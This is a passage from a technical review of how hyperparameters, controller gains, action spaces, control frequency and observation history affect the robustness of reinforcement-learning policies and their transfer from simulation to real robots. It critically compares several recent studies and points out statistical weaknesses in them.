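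**Parameter sharing.** Agents that share parameters all run the same network, so each agent's experience helps train the others. But sharing makes it harder for agents to specialize and gives them all the same weaknesses. On average, it lowered all three measures. It raised the nominal return from 11.6 to 18.6 in a StarCraft task, but hurt performance in MuJoCo, where agents control very different joints.

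The paper recommends sharing for interchangeable agents because it helped in the traffic tasks when combined with other settings. However, the main text gives the traffic agents as an example of agents that need different strategies, while an appendix describes them as similar. The advice is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak.

**Exploration.** A larger entropy bonus improved all three measures for MAPPO and HAPPO, and Li and colleagues cite Eysenbach and Levine's theorem as one explanation. For MADDPG, the effect of more action noise depended on the task. MADDPG usually adds noise throughout training, so a large amount can keep pushing a good policy into bad states. The weights for the largest entropy bonus differ in sign between nominal score and robustness, similar to the trade-off in Enders and colleagues' delivery task.

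No discount factor was best overall. In combination with other settings, 0.9 and 0.95 worked well for the robotic hands and the power grids, which have short episodes, while the traffic and quadrotor tasks did better with higher values. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5 percent of its value, compared with 61 percent at 0.99. Discounting this heavily does little harm in an 80-step episode if useful rewards come quickly, but in a 1,600-step episode it can leave a distant goal with almost no influence on what the agent learns.

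The paper's significance tests make these results look more certain than they are. Most of the tests compare 162 pairs of scores (18 tasks × three algorithms × three measures). They apparently count the three measures, nominal score, robustness and resilience, as independent evidence, although all three depend on how well the same models trained.

### Early stopping and the combined gains

Early stopping usually means ending a run before the model overfits, but Li and colleagues complete the run and keep the saved copy with the highest sum of nominal score, robustness and resilience. Compared with keeping the last copy, this raised nominal score by 2.85 percent, robustness by 13.62 percent and resilience by 2.48 percent. Robustness gained most because it continued to change after the nominal score had levelled off. Underspecification can therefore appear within a single run, where copies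 with similar scores on the training curve can differ in robustness.

The size of the gain is less certain, because the same scores are used to choose the copy and to report the improvement. By design, the chosen copy can't have a lower sum than the last one. A fairer test would use some disturbances to choose the copy and others to measure the gain. The gain might then be much smaller, because robustness carried over poorly from one kind of disturbance to another.

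The main result has a similar problem, because some of the improvement could come from luck in the selection. For each task, Li and colleagues picked the combination of settings with the best combined performance on the three measures. Compared with the defaults, nominal performance was 52.60 percent higher, robustness 34.78 percent higher and resilience 60.34 percent higher. If 22 versions were equally good and their measured scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them would still score about 10 points above the average.

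The percentages are also easy to misread. The paper measures change relative to what default training achieved:

$$\text{change}=\frac{R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Suppose an untrained policy scores 0, and the new settings raise the nominal score from 100 to 150, a gain of 50 percent. If the score under a severe attack rises from 10 to 14, the formula gives a 40 percent gain in robustness, although the policy still fails under attack and its generalization gap has grown from 90 to 136. A gain of 34.78 percent therefore doesn't mean that the policies kept a third more of their nominal performance.

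Li and colleagues also applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a robust multi-agent RL algorithm that had played no part in the selection. The gains were even larger, at 89.43, 65.83 and 82.96 percent, so luck in the selection does not explain all of the improvement. Because the tasks and disturbances were the same, this doesn't test the settings on a new problem, but it suggests that the default settings were poor for many of these tasks. Tuning for each task improved both nominal performance and robustness, but it did not produce one set of values that a builder could copy.

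### Moving policies between two simulators

Kong and colleagues changed several settings at once to look for interactions. They trained single agents with PPO, SAC, DDPG and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, to balance a pendulum and to move three simulated robots. For each algorithm and task, they drew 100 combinations of four settings, including learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and discount factors from 0.8 to 0.999. For each combination, they trained three seeds in MuJoCo and tested them in PyBullet, then trained three more in PyBullet and tested them in MuJoCo, for a total of 9,600 models.

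They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to work out how much each setting contributed to the generalization gap. The table shows made-up gaps for two settings.

| Learning rate | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.008 | 250 | 50 |

Changing both settings lowers the gap by 350. The learning rate accounts for 150 of this if it changes first and 250 if it changes second, an average of 200. The discount factor accounts for 100 if it changes first and 200 if it changes second, an average of 150. These averages are the Shapley values, which add up to 350. With more settings, the average covers every possible order. Kong and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the gap from the settings, then calculated Shapley values for the model's predictions.

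Lower discount factors were associated with smaller gaps for all four algorithms. Higher learning rates were also associated with smaller gaps for PPO, A2C and DDPG, while for SAC the learning rate mattered less than two other settings. The learning rate and discount factor interacted most strongly in DDPG, where gaps were near zero with learning rates of at least 0.006 and discount factors below 0.88, but exceeded 400 with lower learning rates and discount factors above 0.92. The simulated runner HalfCheetah was the most sensitive task, and the pendulum was the least sensitive.

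Kong and colleagues argue that a high learning rate helps an agent adapt and that a low discount factor keeps it from overfitting to long sequences of events in one simulator. But weaker training can also shrink the gap. At a discount factor of 0.8, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 1 percent of its value, which could easily prevent an agent from learning to run well. Their highest learning rate is more than 30 times the 0.0003 that Chen and colleagues often use for PPO and SAC.

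The examples of good and bad settings make this explanation likely. The fitted model's best combination was an A2C agent with a high learning rate and a low discount factor. The real agents closest to this combination had an average gap of -133 across the eight pairs of task and direction. A negative gap means that an agent scored higher in an unfamiliar simulator than in the one where it trained, which more likely reflects weak training or an easier test simulator than exceptional robustness. One HalfCheetah agent with a gap of -816 accounts for most of the average, which is -35 without it.

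The worst combination was an SAC agent with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. One of the closest real agents, on HalfCheetah, had a gap of 5,175. Unless it scored far below zero after the transfer, it must have scored thousands in training. For comparison, Kong and colleagues quote a return of 3,041 for a published A2C agent on the same task in MuJoCo. The "worst" agent may therefore have been one of the strongest in training, and it could have outscored the "best" one in both simulators. Readers can't check this because the comparison lists only the gaps.

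Short training adds to the problem. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, a twentieth as many as Chen and colleagues used for their PPO agent. In a network-defence task in *SoK* (2026), two PPO agents, one with a changed learning rate and one with a changed discount factor, were still improving at 2.5 million steps. In a very short run, a higher learning rate may help mainly because the agent learns more before training ends. SAC usually needs fewer steps than A2C, so it may also have had more performance to lose.

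The experiment shows that the learning rate and discount factor can interact, but it doesn't show which settings make a policy robust. Ranking the same 9,600 models by their return in the second simulator would be much more informative.

### Robots that continue to learn

A policy that transfers badly can also continue training on the real machine. *What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach in more than 100 training runs on three robots. A Franka Emika Panda arm picked up a cube using camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 followed speed and turning commands, and a remote-controlled race car parked at a target. The policies keep training during these tests, so the scores measure adaptation rather than robustness.

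Policies trained with SAC succeeded at all three tasks in simulation. On the real machines, the arm reached the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its target. Further training did not necessarily help and could destroy what the policy had learned. In states that the simulator had modelled badly, the critic could greatly overestimate the value of some actions. The actor then learned to choose those actions, which led to more states where the critic was wrong.

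The researchers use an earlier theoretical result to explain when this happens. An update is guaranteed to improve the policy only if its expected improvement is more than twice the critic's error. If an update is expected to add 1 unit of return and the error is 0.3, the guaranteed gain is 0.4. If the error is 0.6, the lower bound on the gain is -0.2, so the policy could get worse.

On all three robots, training stayed unstable and did not improve the policy when the actor and critic had the same learning rate and were updated equally often, which is a common default. Training became stable when As and colleagues lowered the actor's learning rate to 0.00001 and updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates. The robot experiments changed both settings at once, but in simulated tests that varied them separately, a lower actor learning rate and less frequent actor updates worked better.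 The pattern was much the same for TD3, which normally updates its actor after every second critic update.

They also tried two ways of giving the critic better data. In a warm start, the robot runs the unchanged policy for several episodes before it begins to learn. With retained data, each batch of examples starts as half old and half new experience, then gradually shifts to new experience only.

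| Choice | Arm | Four-legged robot | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal actor and critic updates | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| Slower, rarer actor updates | Stable learning | Stable learning | Stable learning |
| No warm start | Still learns well | Much worse | Much worse |
| Data kept from earlier real trials | Faster learning | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Data kept from simulation | Better than a warm start | Not reported | Better than a warm start |

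Runs with equal updates still failed after a warm start, so better data was not a substitute for a slower actor. With the stable settings, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets. Each comparison used three seeds, which is few by the standards of simulation, but the equal-update default failed on three very different machines, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

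In one experiment, As and colleagues did test fixed policies. They trained the four-legged robot with either 128 or 8,192 simulated environments running in parallel, each with its own randomized physics. The two policies scored about the same in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained with 8,192 environments achieved 2.64 times the return of the other. Someone who looked only at the simulated scores would have seen no reason to use the extra environments.

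They also list three mistakes that can ruin a run without causing an error message. All of them occur when a program saves a policy in simulation and later resumes training:

- It restores the network's weights but not the state of the optimizer, which includes running averages that determine the size of each update.
- It restores the critic but not its target network, a slowly changing copy that supplies the critic's training targets. The mismatch can make the critic, and then the actor, unlearn.
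- It resets SAC's entropy coefficient, which changes during training, and so suddenly alters the size of the entropy bonus.

A paper could report every learning rate correctly and still omit these details.

### Where the three experiments agree and conflict

The experiments measure different things, so their numbers can't be put on one scale.

| | Li and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | As and colleagues |
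|---|---|---|---|
| Policy during the test | Fixed | Fixed | Mostly still learning |
| Shift | 13 simulated disturbances | A different simulator | Simulation to a real robot |
| Main score | Return relative to default training | Generalization gap | Return per episode |
| Learning rate | Separate for actor and critic | One value per agent | Separate for actor and critic |
| Discount factor | 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.8 to 0.999 | Not studied |

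Researchers agree most strongly that the critic should learn faster than the actor. Li and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate in teams of simulated agents, and As and colleagues slowed the actor on real robots. Both cite the same theory, but a faster critic may help for different reasons in the two settings. On a real robot, a slow actor protects a working policy while the critic adjusts to new physics. Li and colleagues trained their policies from scratch and stopped training before the disturbances began, so a faster critic could help only by producing a better policy during training.

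Studies differ on the overall learning rate. Kong and colleagues favour high values, As and colleagues use a very low one for the actor, and Li and colleagues found no general preference. The difference may come partly from the training setup, because a new agent with only 100,000 steps to learn needs large updates, but these could undo what a pretrained policy has already learned. Kong and colleagues used a single rate for each agent, so we can't tell from their results whether the actor or the critic benefited from a high rate.

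The studies disagree more seriously about discounting. Li and colleagues found that low discount factors suit short episodes and high ones suit long episodes. Kong and colleagues found that low discount factors gave smaller performance gaps between simulators, even on running and walking tasks, where an episode can last 1,000 steps. Both findings could be correct if a low discount factor shrinks the gap by reducing performance in both simulators.

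However, low discount factors do not always shrink the gap. At the cliff, a robot trained with a discount factor of 0.95 takes the shortcut, and its success rate drops from 60 to 35 percent if the risk of falling rises from 5 to 10 percent per step after training. A robot trained with 0.99 takes the detour and reaches the goal every time, even at the higher risk.

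## Observations, actions and timing

A discount factor applies per step rather than per second, so the robot's route past the cliff also depends on how long each step lasts. The builder sets the step length, what the policy receives at each step and what its output means. Several of these decisions barely change the training score but can determine whether a policy works on a real robot.

### One control step on a robot arm

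*Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) uses a Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints, and a policy that issues 50 commands a second, one every 20 milliseconds. Sensors measure the angle and speed of every joint, and a program passes these readings to the policy, in some systems together with earlier ones. The policy outputs seven numbers, which another program converts into target angles. A low-level controller compares the targets with the measured angles 1,000 times a second and computes a torque for each motor, so it updates the torques 20 times for each command.

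| Stage | What the builder decides | How reality can differ from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Which sensors to use and how to filter them | Noise, constant offsets, blocked views |
| History | How many past readings and commands to keep | Late or missing readings |
| Policy output | Whether a number means a torque, a position or a speed, and its scale | Safety software limits or smooths the command |
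| Low-level controller | Its gains and update rate | The simulated controller updates less often |
| Motor | How to model its response | Friction, wear, slow response |
| Delay | How often the policy acts, and whether to simulate delays | Reading, computing and sending take time |

To keep training fast, the simulator in this study computed the physics only 100 times a second. For each command, it therefore ran two physics steps, while the real controller made 20 updates.

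A standard simulator also pauses while the policy computes. An action takes effect at once, and the next reading comes exactly one step later. On a real machine, part of the step goes to reading sensors and running the network. *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025), which trains a robot to polish surfaces, used 50 commands a second in simulation but only 20 on the real robot. The robot spent 33 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond step waiting for the action to take effect before the next reading, and a faster rate would have shortened that wait.

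The one-number controller from earlier shows why delay matters. Suppose each reading is one step old and the motor strength is 1, so that

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,x_{t-1}$$

The swings around the target shrink by about 11 percent per step with $k=0.8$ and grow by about 10 percent per step with $k=1.2$. The two gains have equal costs without the delay, so training in a simulator that omits it gives no reason to prefer $k=0.8$.

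Adding the previous command to the observation can solve this problem. The current distance is the old reading plus the last command, $x_t=x_{t-1}+u_{t-1}$, so a policy that receives both can compute it. The policy will learn to do this only if the delay is present in training.

### Controller gains

For one joint, the low-level controller computes

$$\tau=K_p\,(q_{\text{target}}-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

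where $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ the joint's angle and $\dot q$ its speed. (The controller on the real arm also adds a feedforward torque.) The stiffness $K_p$ acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the damping $K_d$ resists movement. Engineers call a controller with a low $K_p$ compliant. Whether the joint overshoots depends on the damping ratio,

$$\zeta=\frac{K_d}{2\sqrt{mK_p}}$$

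where $m$ is the joint's inertia. Below 1, the joint is underdamped and swings past the target. Above 1, it is overdamped and approaches slowly without overshooting. With $m=1$ and $K_p=100$, the dividing line is at $K_d=20$, and with $K_p=400$ it is at $K_d=40$.

Engineers usually choose stiff gains for precise work and compliant gains for tasks that involve contact. Bronars and colleagues argue that this rule makes less sense when a learned policy sets the targets, because the policy can compensate. If someone pushes a compliant arm, the policy can resist by moving the target far in the opposite direction. They trained one policy to hold its position and another to yield. The first policy's controller was 32 times less stiff than the second's, but its arm was about five times stiffer overall.

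They then trained PPO policies with gains that varied by a factor of more than 100. For each gain setting, they searched again for suitable action scales, which determine how far the policy's output moves the target. A controller with a tenth of the stiffness needs a target ten times as far away to produce the same torque. After retuning, they found policies with success rates of at least 99 percent at all four extremes of stiffness and damping, on all seven tasks. The tasks included lifting a cube, opening a drawer and making a humanoid robot walk. The standard for walking was low, since a robot passed if it exceeded 40 percent of the commanded speed. Still, the results give little reason to prefer one gain setting on the basis of its success rate in simulation.

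### Gains and transfer to the real arm

The gains mattered much more on the real arm. Bronars and colleagues tested 49 combinations of stiffness and damping. For each one, they moved the real arm in a smooth wave and adjusted the simulator's motor parameters until the simulated arm moved the same way. They then trained policies in that simulator and ran them on the real arm without further training.

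The simulator matched the real arm best with stiff, overdamped gains, where its error was less than a tenth of that with other gains. But policies with those gains transferred worst. The table gives the average difference between the simulated and real movements, calculated as squared position error plus squared velocity error.

| Task | Stiff, overdamped gains | Other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reach given joint angles | 0.043 | 0.010 |
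| The same, with randomized physics in training | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Reach a given hand position and orientation | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The main failure was rapid shaking. The low-level controller was stable when it followed smooth commands, so the shaking came from the policy and the controller acting together. Bronars and colleagues propose that a stiff, overdamped controller responds to small deviations with large torques, so a slight error in the simulated physics causes a reading that was rare in training. The policy then reacts with an unusual command, and the controller follows it forcefully, which produces an even more unusual reading. As evidence, they found that real and simulated readings overlapped closely for compliant, overdamped gains but hardly at all for stiff, overdamped gains.

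This would also explain why a good match in the first test was misleading. High damping suppresses the effects of flexible joints, and high stiffness hides errors in the simulated friction and gravity. A stiff arm following a smooth wave is therefore easy to simulate, but such a wave contains few of the fast movements that occur when the arm shakes.

Damping has opposite effects depending on where the errors come from. Bronars and colleagues prove that if a policy's errors are random and independent, with variance $\sigma^2$, the resulting variance in a joint's position is

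$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta q]=\frac{\sigma^2K_p}{2K_d}$$

With $K_p=400$, raising $K_d$ from 40 to 80 halves this variance from $5\sigma^2$ to $2.5\sigma^2$. More damping helped policies that learned by imitating demonstrations, as the formula suggests, but it coincided with larger transfer errors in all three tests on the real arm. The formula leaves out the feedback loop, in which the arm's movement changes the policy's next command.

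Randomizing the simulator's motor parameters by up to 10 percent did not remove the shaking. The error was higher in both groups than it had been without randomization, and it was still more than three times as large with stiff, overdamped gains. One possible reason is that the randomized parameters did not cover some differences between the simulator and the real robot. For example, the real controller updates ten times as often as the simulated physics, and the real robot limits changes in torque to 990 newton-metres per second. If a target jumps by 0.1 radians, a stiffness of 400 requires 40 newton-metres, which takes about 40 milliseconds to build up under that limit, while a stiffness of 40 requires 4 newton-metres, which takes about 4 milliseconds. Stiff gains would therefore reach the limit much more often.

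The error measure compares the real movement with the simulated one, not with the goal, so it counts a different path as error even when the arm reaches its target. The paper's p-values, as small as $10^{-36}$, also overstate the certainty. Comparing 49 gain settings cannot produce a value that small, so the test must treat individual trials as independent, although the 30 trials at one setting apparently share a policy. The consistent trend across the separately trained policies is more convincing than these p-values.

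### Speed or acceleration for a race car

*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski et al., 2025) compares two PPO policies that differed only in what one output meant. Both drove a small remote-controlled car around a 17-metre track, with a new command every 0.05 seconds in training. Both chose the steering angle. One also chose the wheel speed, and the other chose the wheel acceleration, which a program added up over time to get the speed command.

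The two policies reached about the same reward in simulation. On the real track, the speed policy often left the track by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing. The acceleration policy left the track only slightly during its 20 test laps and averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, while an expert human driver averaged 5.94.

The acceleration limit was 5 metres per second squared, so the speed command could change by at most 0.25 metres per second in one step. The speed policy could command any change at once. In simulation, an abrupt command may save a little time without a drawback if the modelled motor and tyres can follow it well. On a slippery floor, the same command can make the wheels spin.

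Describing the motor and steering more accurately also helped. In the main simulator, the steering angle $\delta$ follows its command with a lag:

$$\dot\delta=\frac{\delta_{\text{command}}-\delta}{T_\delta}$$

After $T_\delta$ seconds, the wheels have completed about 63 percent of a sudden steering change. A policy trained without this lag or a similar one for wheel speed steered too late on the real car and averaged 6.79 seconds per lap, 18 percent slower. It stayed slightly closer to the track limits, so omitting the lags reduced speed rather than safety.

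By contrast, changing how the policy observed the track made little difference. A policy that received the curvature and width of the track ahead averaged 5.77 seconds per lap, while one that received only the distance travelled along the lap averaged 5.81 seconds. Both drove the track on which they had trained, so these lap times don't measure generalization. On a new track, the second policy could not work out where the corners are from distance alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues also do not report multiple seeds for these comparisons, which makes such a small difference hard to interpret.

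### Action spaces for robot arms

A policy's action space is the set of commands it can issue. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 action spaces on a Franka Emika Panda arm. The policies were trained with PPO and issued 60 commands a second to reach points in space or push a box. For each action space and task, the researchers trained five seeds and tested the best three on the real arm. The table shows success rates in percent for seven of the 13 action spaces.

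| What the policy commands | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 |
| Change from the current joint position | 100 | 86 | 99 | 48 |
| Change from the last joint target | 100 | 69 | 90 | 36 |
| Joint velocity | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Hand position | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 |
| Hand velocity | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 |
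| Joint torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | Too dangerous to test |

All seven succeeded at simulated reaching at least 99 percent of the time, but their real-world success rates ranged from 6 to 100 percent. Joint velocity was the most reliable choice overall.

Aljalbout and colleagues give two main reasons for the differences. First, when a policy commands velocities, the controller adds them up, so the position target changes gradually. Second, policies transferred better when the arm could nearly reach each target within one step. Movement toward a distant target depends on how the controller and motors behave along the way, which is where simulation and reality differ. A policy that commands joint positions directly can choose a target at the other end of the joint's range at every step.

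The real robot also had a filter and a rate limiter that the simulator lacked. They smoothed or restricted commands in every action space except torque. Direct joint-position policies broke the robot's motion limits at every step, so this safety software must have changed their behaviour considerably. Adding the rate limiter to the simulator made learning much worse. The researchers think this is because the limiter's effect depends on earlier commands, which the policy did not receive. If so, adding those commands to the observation might have helped.

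Violations of the motion limits do not fully explain which policies succeed. In the pushing task, policies that commanded a change from the last joint target broke the limits 3 percent of the time but succeeded in only 36 percent of trials. Joint-velocity policies broke them 66 percent of the time and succeeded in 90 percent of trials.

The paper also measures the error when the simulator replays a real run's commands, but this predicts transfer equally poorly. In reaching, the error was 0.22 radians when actions set joint positions directly and 0.45 radians when they set changes from the current position, yet the second option transferred far better. Replaying commands removes the policy's feedback, which can correct some errors and amplify others.

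### Conflicting results with a camera

Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, studied four action spaces on the same type of arm, but their policies also received images from a wrist camera. For each action space, they trained ten PPO policies to lift a small block and ten more to push it. The policies issued 25 commands a second.

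In simulation, lifting succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time with every action space. On the real arm, the researchers ran 12 lifting trials and 10 pushing trials per action space.

| What the policy commands | Real lifting success | Median distance pushed | Action scale for lifting, simulated → real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100% | 0.405 m | 1.0 → 0.20 |
| Change in joint position | 100% | 0.104 m | 0.05 → 0.06 |
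| Change in hand pose | 42% | 0.050 m | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Hand velocity | 0% | 0.000 m | 0.05 → 0.01 |

Joint velocity did well again, but position commands did much better here than the earlier results might suggest. In lifting, they were faster than joint velocity, with a median time of 2.12 seconds against 3.58. The results seem to conflict mostly because "position" refers to different kinds of command. Azimi and colleagues tested changes from the current joint position, not direct position targets. Aljalbout and colleagues had also found that such changes transfer fairly well in reaching, with 86 percent success, and less well in pushing. Joint velocity was clearly better for pushing in both studies.

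The results for hand velocity conflict more seriously, with 73 percent success in one pushing task and almost no movement of the block in the other. The two systems convert these commands differently. Aljalbout and colleagues turned the desired hand velocity into joint velocities. Azimi and colleagues first calculated joint positions for a slightly shifted hand, then divided the difference from the current positions by the duration of the time step. They suspect that small errors in the arm's modelled geometry affect this calculation and that some of the resulting joint movements are too abrupt for real motors.

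The action scales could also explain the result. On the real robot, the hand-velocity policy ran at a fifth of its training scale, so each command moved the hand much less than in training. Joint velocity still worked after a similar reduction, which suggests that it tolerates such a change well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action space, because the scale changed by different amounts across the four options. The researchers also reduced the stiffness of the position controller and kept the hand-pose policy from moving too close to the robot's base.

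Policy selection adds more uncertainty. For lifting, Azimi and colleagues took the two policies with the highest simulated returns for each action space and reported the one that did better on the real arm. Twelve successes in 12 trials are also compatible with a true success rate of about 78 percent. The larger differences are probably real, but a 100 percent success rate in this table doesn't mean the policy is reliable.

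Their measurements support the idea that velocity commands smooth movement. Joint velocity had the lowest jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, of the four learned options in both real tasks. Suppose a policy's output flips between its two extremes at every step. With the scales used for real lifting, a joint-velocity command of 0.20 radians per second moves the joint by at most 0.008 radians in 40 milliseconds, while a position command shifts the target by 0.06 radians in one direction and then 0.06 in the other. Smoother movement did not mean fewer collisions, however. In pushing, the joint-velocity policy had a median of eight collisions per trial, while both policies that used the softened position controller had a median of zero.

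A builder can also discourage abrupt commands through the reward. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained policies for an arm with air-powered artificial muscles. Each action changed the current control signal, and the reward penalized large changes. Reducing the penalty's weight from 1,250 to 250 made the policies more jittery and lowered their success on the real arm in all three tasks, including table tennis. The simulator predicted the muscles' forces with a neural network trained on fairly smooth movements, so jittery policies trained in situations where the simulator was less accurate.

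### Control frequency

More frequent commands let a policy respond sooner but also give it more chances to react to its own errors. Bronars and colleagues trained new policies at 10, 20, 50 and 100 commands a second for every gain setting. They counted a real-world trial as a jitter failure if any joint's velocity varied by more than 0.04 radians per second in the last two seconds. The failure rate fell from 21.8 percent at 100 commands a second to 5.0 percent at 10, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20. The threshold hardly affects this result, since the median variation was 0.001 in trials that settled and 0.675 in those that shook.

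Their explanation is that the joints have time to settle between commands, so the policy receives fewer of the unusual readings that occur during rapid movement. The discount factor may also have contributed. They apparently left it at 0.99 for every frequency, so the slower policies were trained to maximise reward over a longer period in seconds, which could also favour coming to rest. Adjusting the discount factor to keep that period constant across frequencies would separate the two effects.

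*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) also reports instability at high command frequencies, but only in some of the controllers it tests on a real cart that balances a pole. A policy that added learned corrections to a conventional controller oscillated at 50 commands a second and oscillated more at 100. A standard deep reinforcement learning policy was severely unstable at 100 commands a second. Small networks trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score, kept the pole stable at both rates.

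Sometimes builders lower the control frequency without testing the effect. *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) reduces it from 3,500 commands a second in earlier work to 10, or 2 for tasks with contact. One reason it gives is that errors accumulate at high frequencies. But it also replaces torque commands with changes in the robot's shape, so any improvement in transfer could come from either decision.

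Control can be too slow. The race car averages about 3 metres per second on a track one metre wide, so it travels 15 centimetres between commands at 20 commands a second and 29 centimetres at 10. *TARC* (2025) lets the policy choose how long to hold each command. On a real remote-controlled car, the reward was almost the same as in simulation when the policy could hold a command for up to four or five steps. With a maximum of ten, the gap between simulation and the real car grew substantially.

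Slower tasks can tolerate slower control. In robot navigation, *NavRL++* (2026) found that performance changed little as long as the policy issued more than 10 commands a second. Input noise, delays and disturbed control each reduced success by about 1 to 3 percent, but combined disturbances reduced it by more than 10 percent, and by over 15 percent in crowded environments. Testing a delay alone can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

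### How history reveals changed dynamics

A single reading often cannot show whether a motor is weak or a floor is slippery. Two readings and the command between them can. In the one-number controller, the machine moves by $b$ times the command, so the motor strength is

$$b=\frac{x_t-x_{t-1}}{u_{t-1}}$$

Suppose the gain is 1.2 and the motor strength $b$ has risen to 1.7. A policy that only receives the current distance overshoots the target by more at each step. A policy with history also overshoots at first, moving the machine from 1 to -1.04, but it can then calculate that $b=1.7$. Its next command, $1.04/1.7=0.61$, brings the machine exactly to the target. The sum of squared distances from the target is 2.08 with history and infinite without it.

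A neural network has to learn something like this calculation from data. Learning it brings no benefit if the motor strength is always 1 in training, so history is useful here only when the dynamics vary during training. Varied dynamics are also harder to handle without history. Czechmanowski and colleagues found that randomizing all of the car's parameters made their policy slower. They attribute this to its lack of memory, which forced it to drive in a way that was safe for every version of the car, but they did not train a policy with memory to check.

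The two main ways to provide history are to add a fixed number of past readings and commands to each observation, or to use a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal values from one step to the next. *VIRAL* (2025) compares both with a policy that receives only the current observation, on a humanoid robot that moves objects using camera images. Both the fixed history and the LSTM, a common recurrent network, consistently did better, and longer histories improved results further.

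### History in walking robots: simulation and hardware

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), Plozza, Apostol and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to climb steps. Its policy received the last ten observations, covering 200 milliseconds, and the physics varied widely during training. In simulation, policies without this history did not learn to perform consistently. The researchers did not test those policies on the real robot, so the experiment shows that history helped training but does not show how much it improved transfer.

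In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the observation history. Their robot had to keep walking after one of its 12 motors lost power. During training, the critic received the true state of each motor, while the actor had to infer it from its own readings. They trained five policies for each history length (1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 observations). Going from one observation to two gave by far the largest increase in simulated reward. Longer histories added little, and the researchers chose three.

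Part of the gain from a second observation could come from information about joint velocity. The actor observed joint angles but not joint velocities, which many other walking robots receive directly, and a second observation lets the policy estimate velocity from the change in angle. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two observations are enough to identify a broken motor. In a separate simulated test with sudden faults, policies with three observations did better than those with one, but velocity estimates could have helped there too.

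Gravina and colleagues tested only the complete method on the real robot. The robot kept walking on flat ground after a knee motor lost power. This is good evidence that the complete system can transfer, but it doesn't show what the history contributed.

Plozza and colleagues compared policies trained with different observation noise, both in simulation and on a real robot. The robot builds a height map of the ground from its cameras, and errors in its estimated position can shift the whole map. Some policies trained with independent random errors at each of the map's 77 points. Others also trained with a shift applied equally to every point, which changed every seven seconds. The two groups scored similarly in simulation, but the policy trained without the shift was worse at climbing real steps, even with the better of two position estimates. Independent errors partly cancel out across the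 map, whereas a uniform shift makes every step look too high or too low. Adding noise in training therefore helps more if it resembles the real sensor's errors.

They also tested an extra depth camera that covers the ground beneath the robot. With this camera, the robot climbed 22.5-centimetre steps in 80 percent of trials, even without the more demanding method of estimating position from camera images. Success dropped noticeably when they removed the camera.

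### The cost of more history

Longer histories can make a policy worse at its task. *HWC-Loco* (2025) compares four lengths for a humanoid robot:

| Observations | Success rate | Goal-tracking score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.13% | 1.07 |
| 10 | 96.73% | 1.10 |
| 20 | 96.53% | 1.08 |
| 40 | 97.38% | 1.02 |

The policy with the longest history, 40 observations, had the highest success rate but followed its goals less accurately than any other, including the policy with no history. Goal tracking was most accurate with 10 observations. The paper suggests that long histories make the policy more cautious.

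Sensor errors also stay in the history. If a sensor reads 0.1 too high, a policy that receives one observation gets an error of length 0.1. With ten observations, the offset appears ten times and the error has length $0.1\sqrt{10}\approx 0.32$. For a network with a Lipschitz bound of 5, the largest change in the action that the bound allows rises from 0.5 to about 1.6. The policy can reduce random noise by averaging several readings. History may therefore make a policy more robust to noise but less robust to a constant offset, and a test with noise alone would miss the harm.

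Inferring the dynamics can fail for a similar reason. In the one-number controller, an error of 0.06 in the measured movement changes the estimate of $b$ by 0.05 after a command of 1.2. Close to the target, where the command might be 0.12, the same error changes the estimate by 0.5. A policy that relies on this estimate could then respond to sensor noise as if the motor were stronger.

Adding information to a single observation can cause similar problems. *SILO* (2026) trains a robot to route cables and varies how many points along the cable the policy receives. The robot succeeded in 1 of 20 trials with one point, 11 with two and 15 with four. The difference between two and four could easily be due to chance, but one point was clearly too few to show how the cable bends. With more than four, objects often blocked the view of the extra points, so the inputs were unlike those in training and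 transfer got worse.

There is less direct evidence that policies come to depend on patterns in their training histories. The closest case is the simulator of the muscle-driven arm, whose network predicts forces from past positions and control signals. Schneider and colleagues note that earlier researchers left out most past readings when using such networks, to avoid overfitting. They suspect that consecutive readings are so similar that the small differences between them are hard for a network to use. When they gave their own network those differences directly, scaled up, closely spaced readings worked best.

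## Training environments and robust training methods

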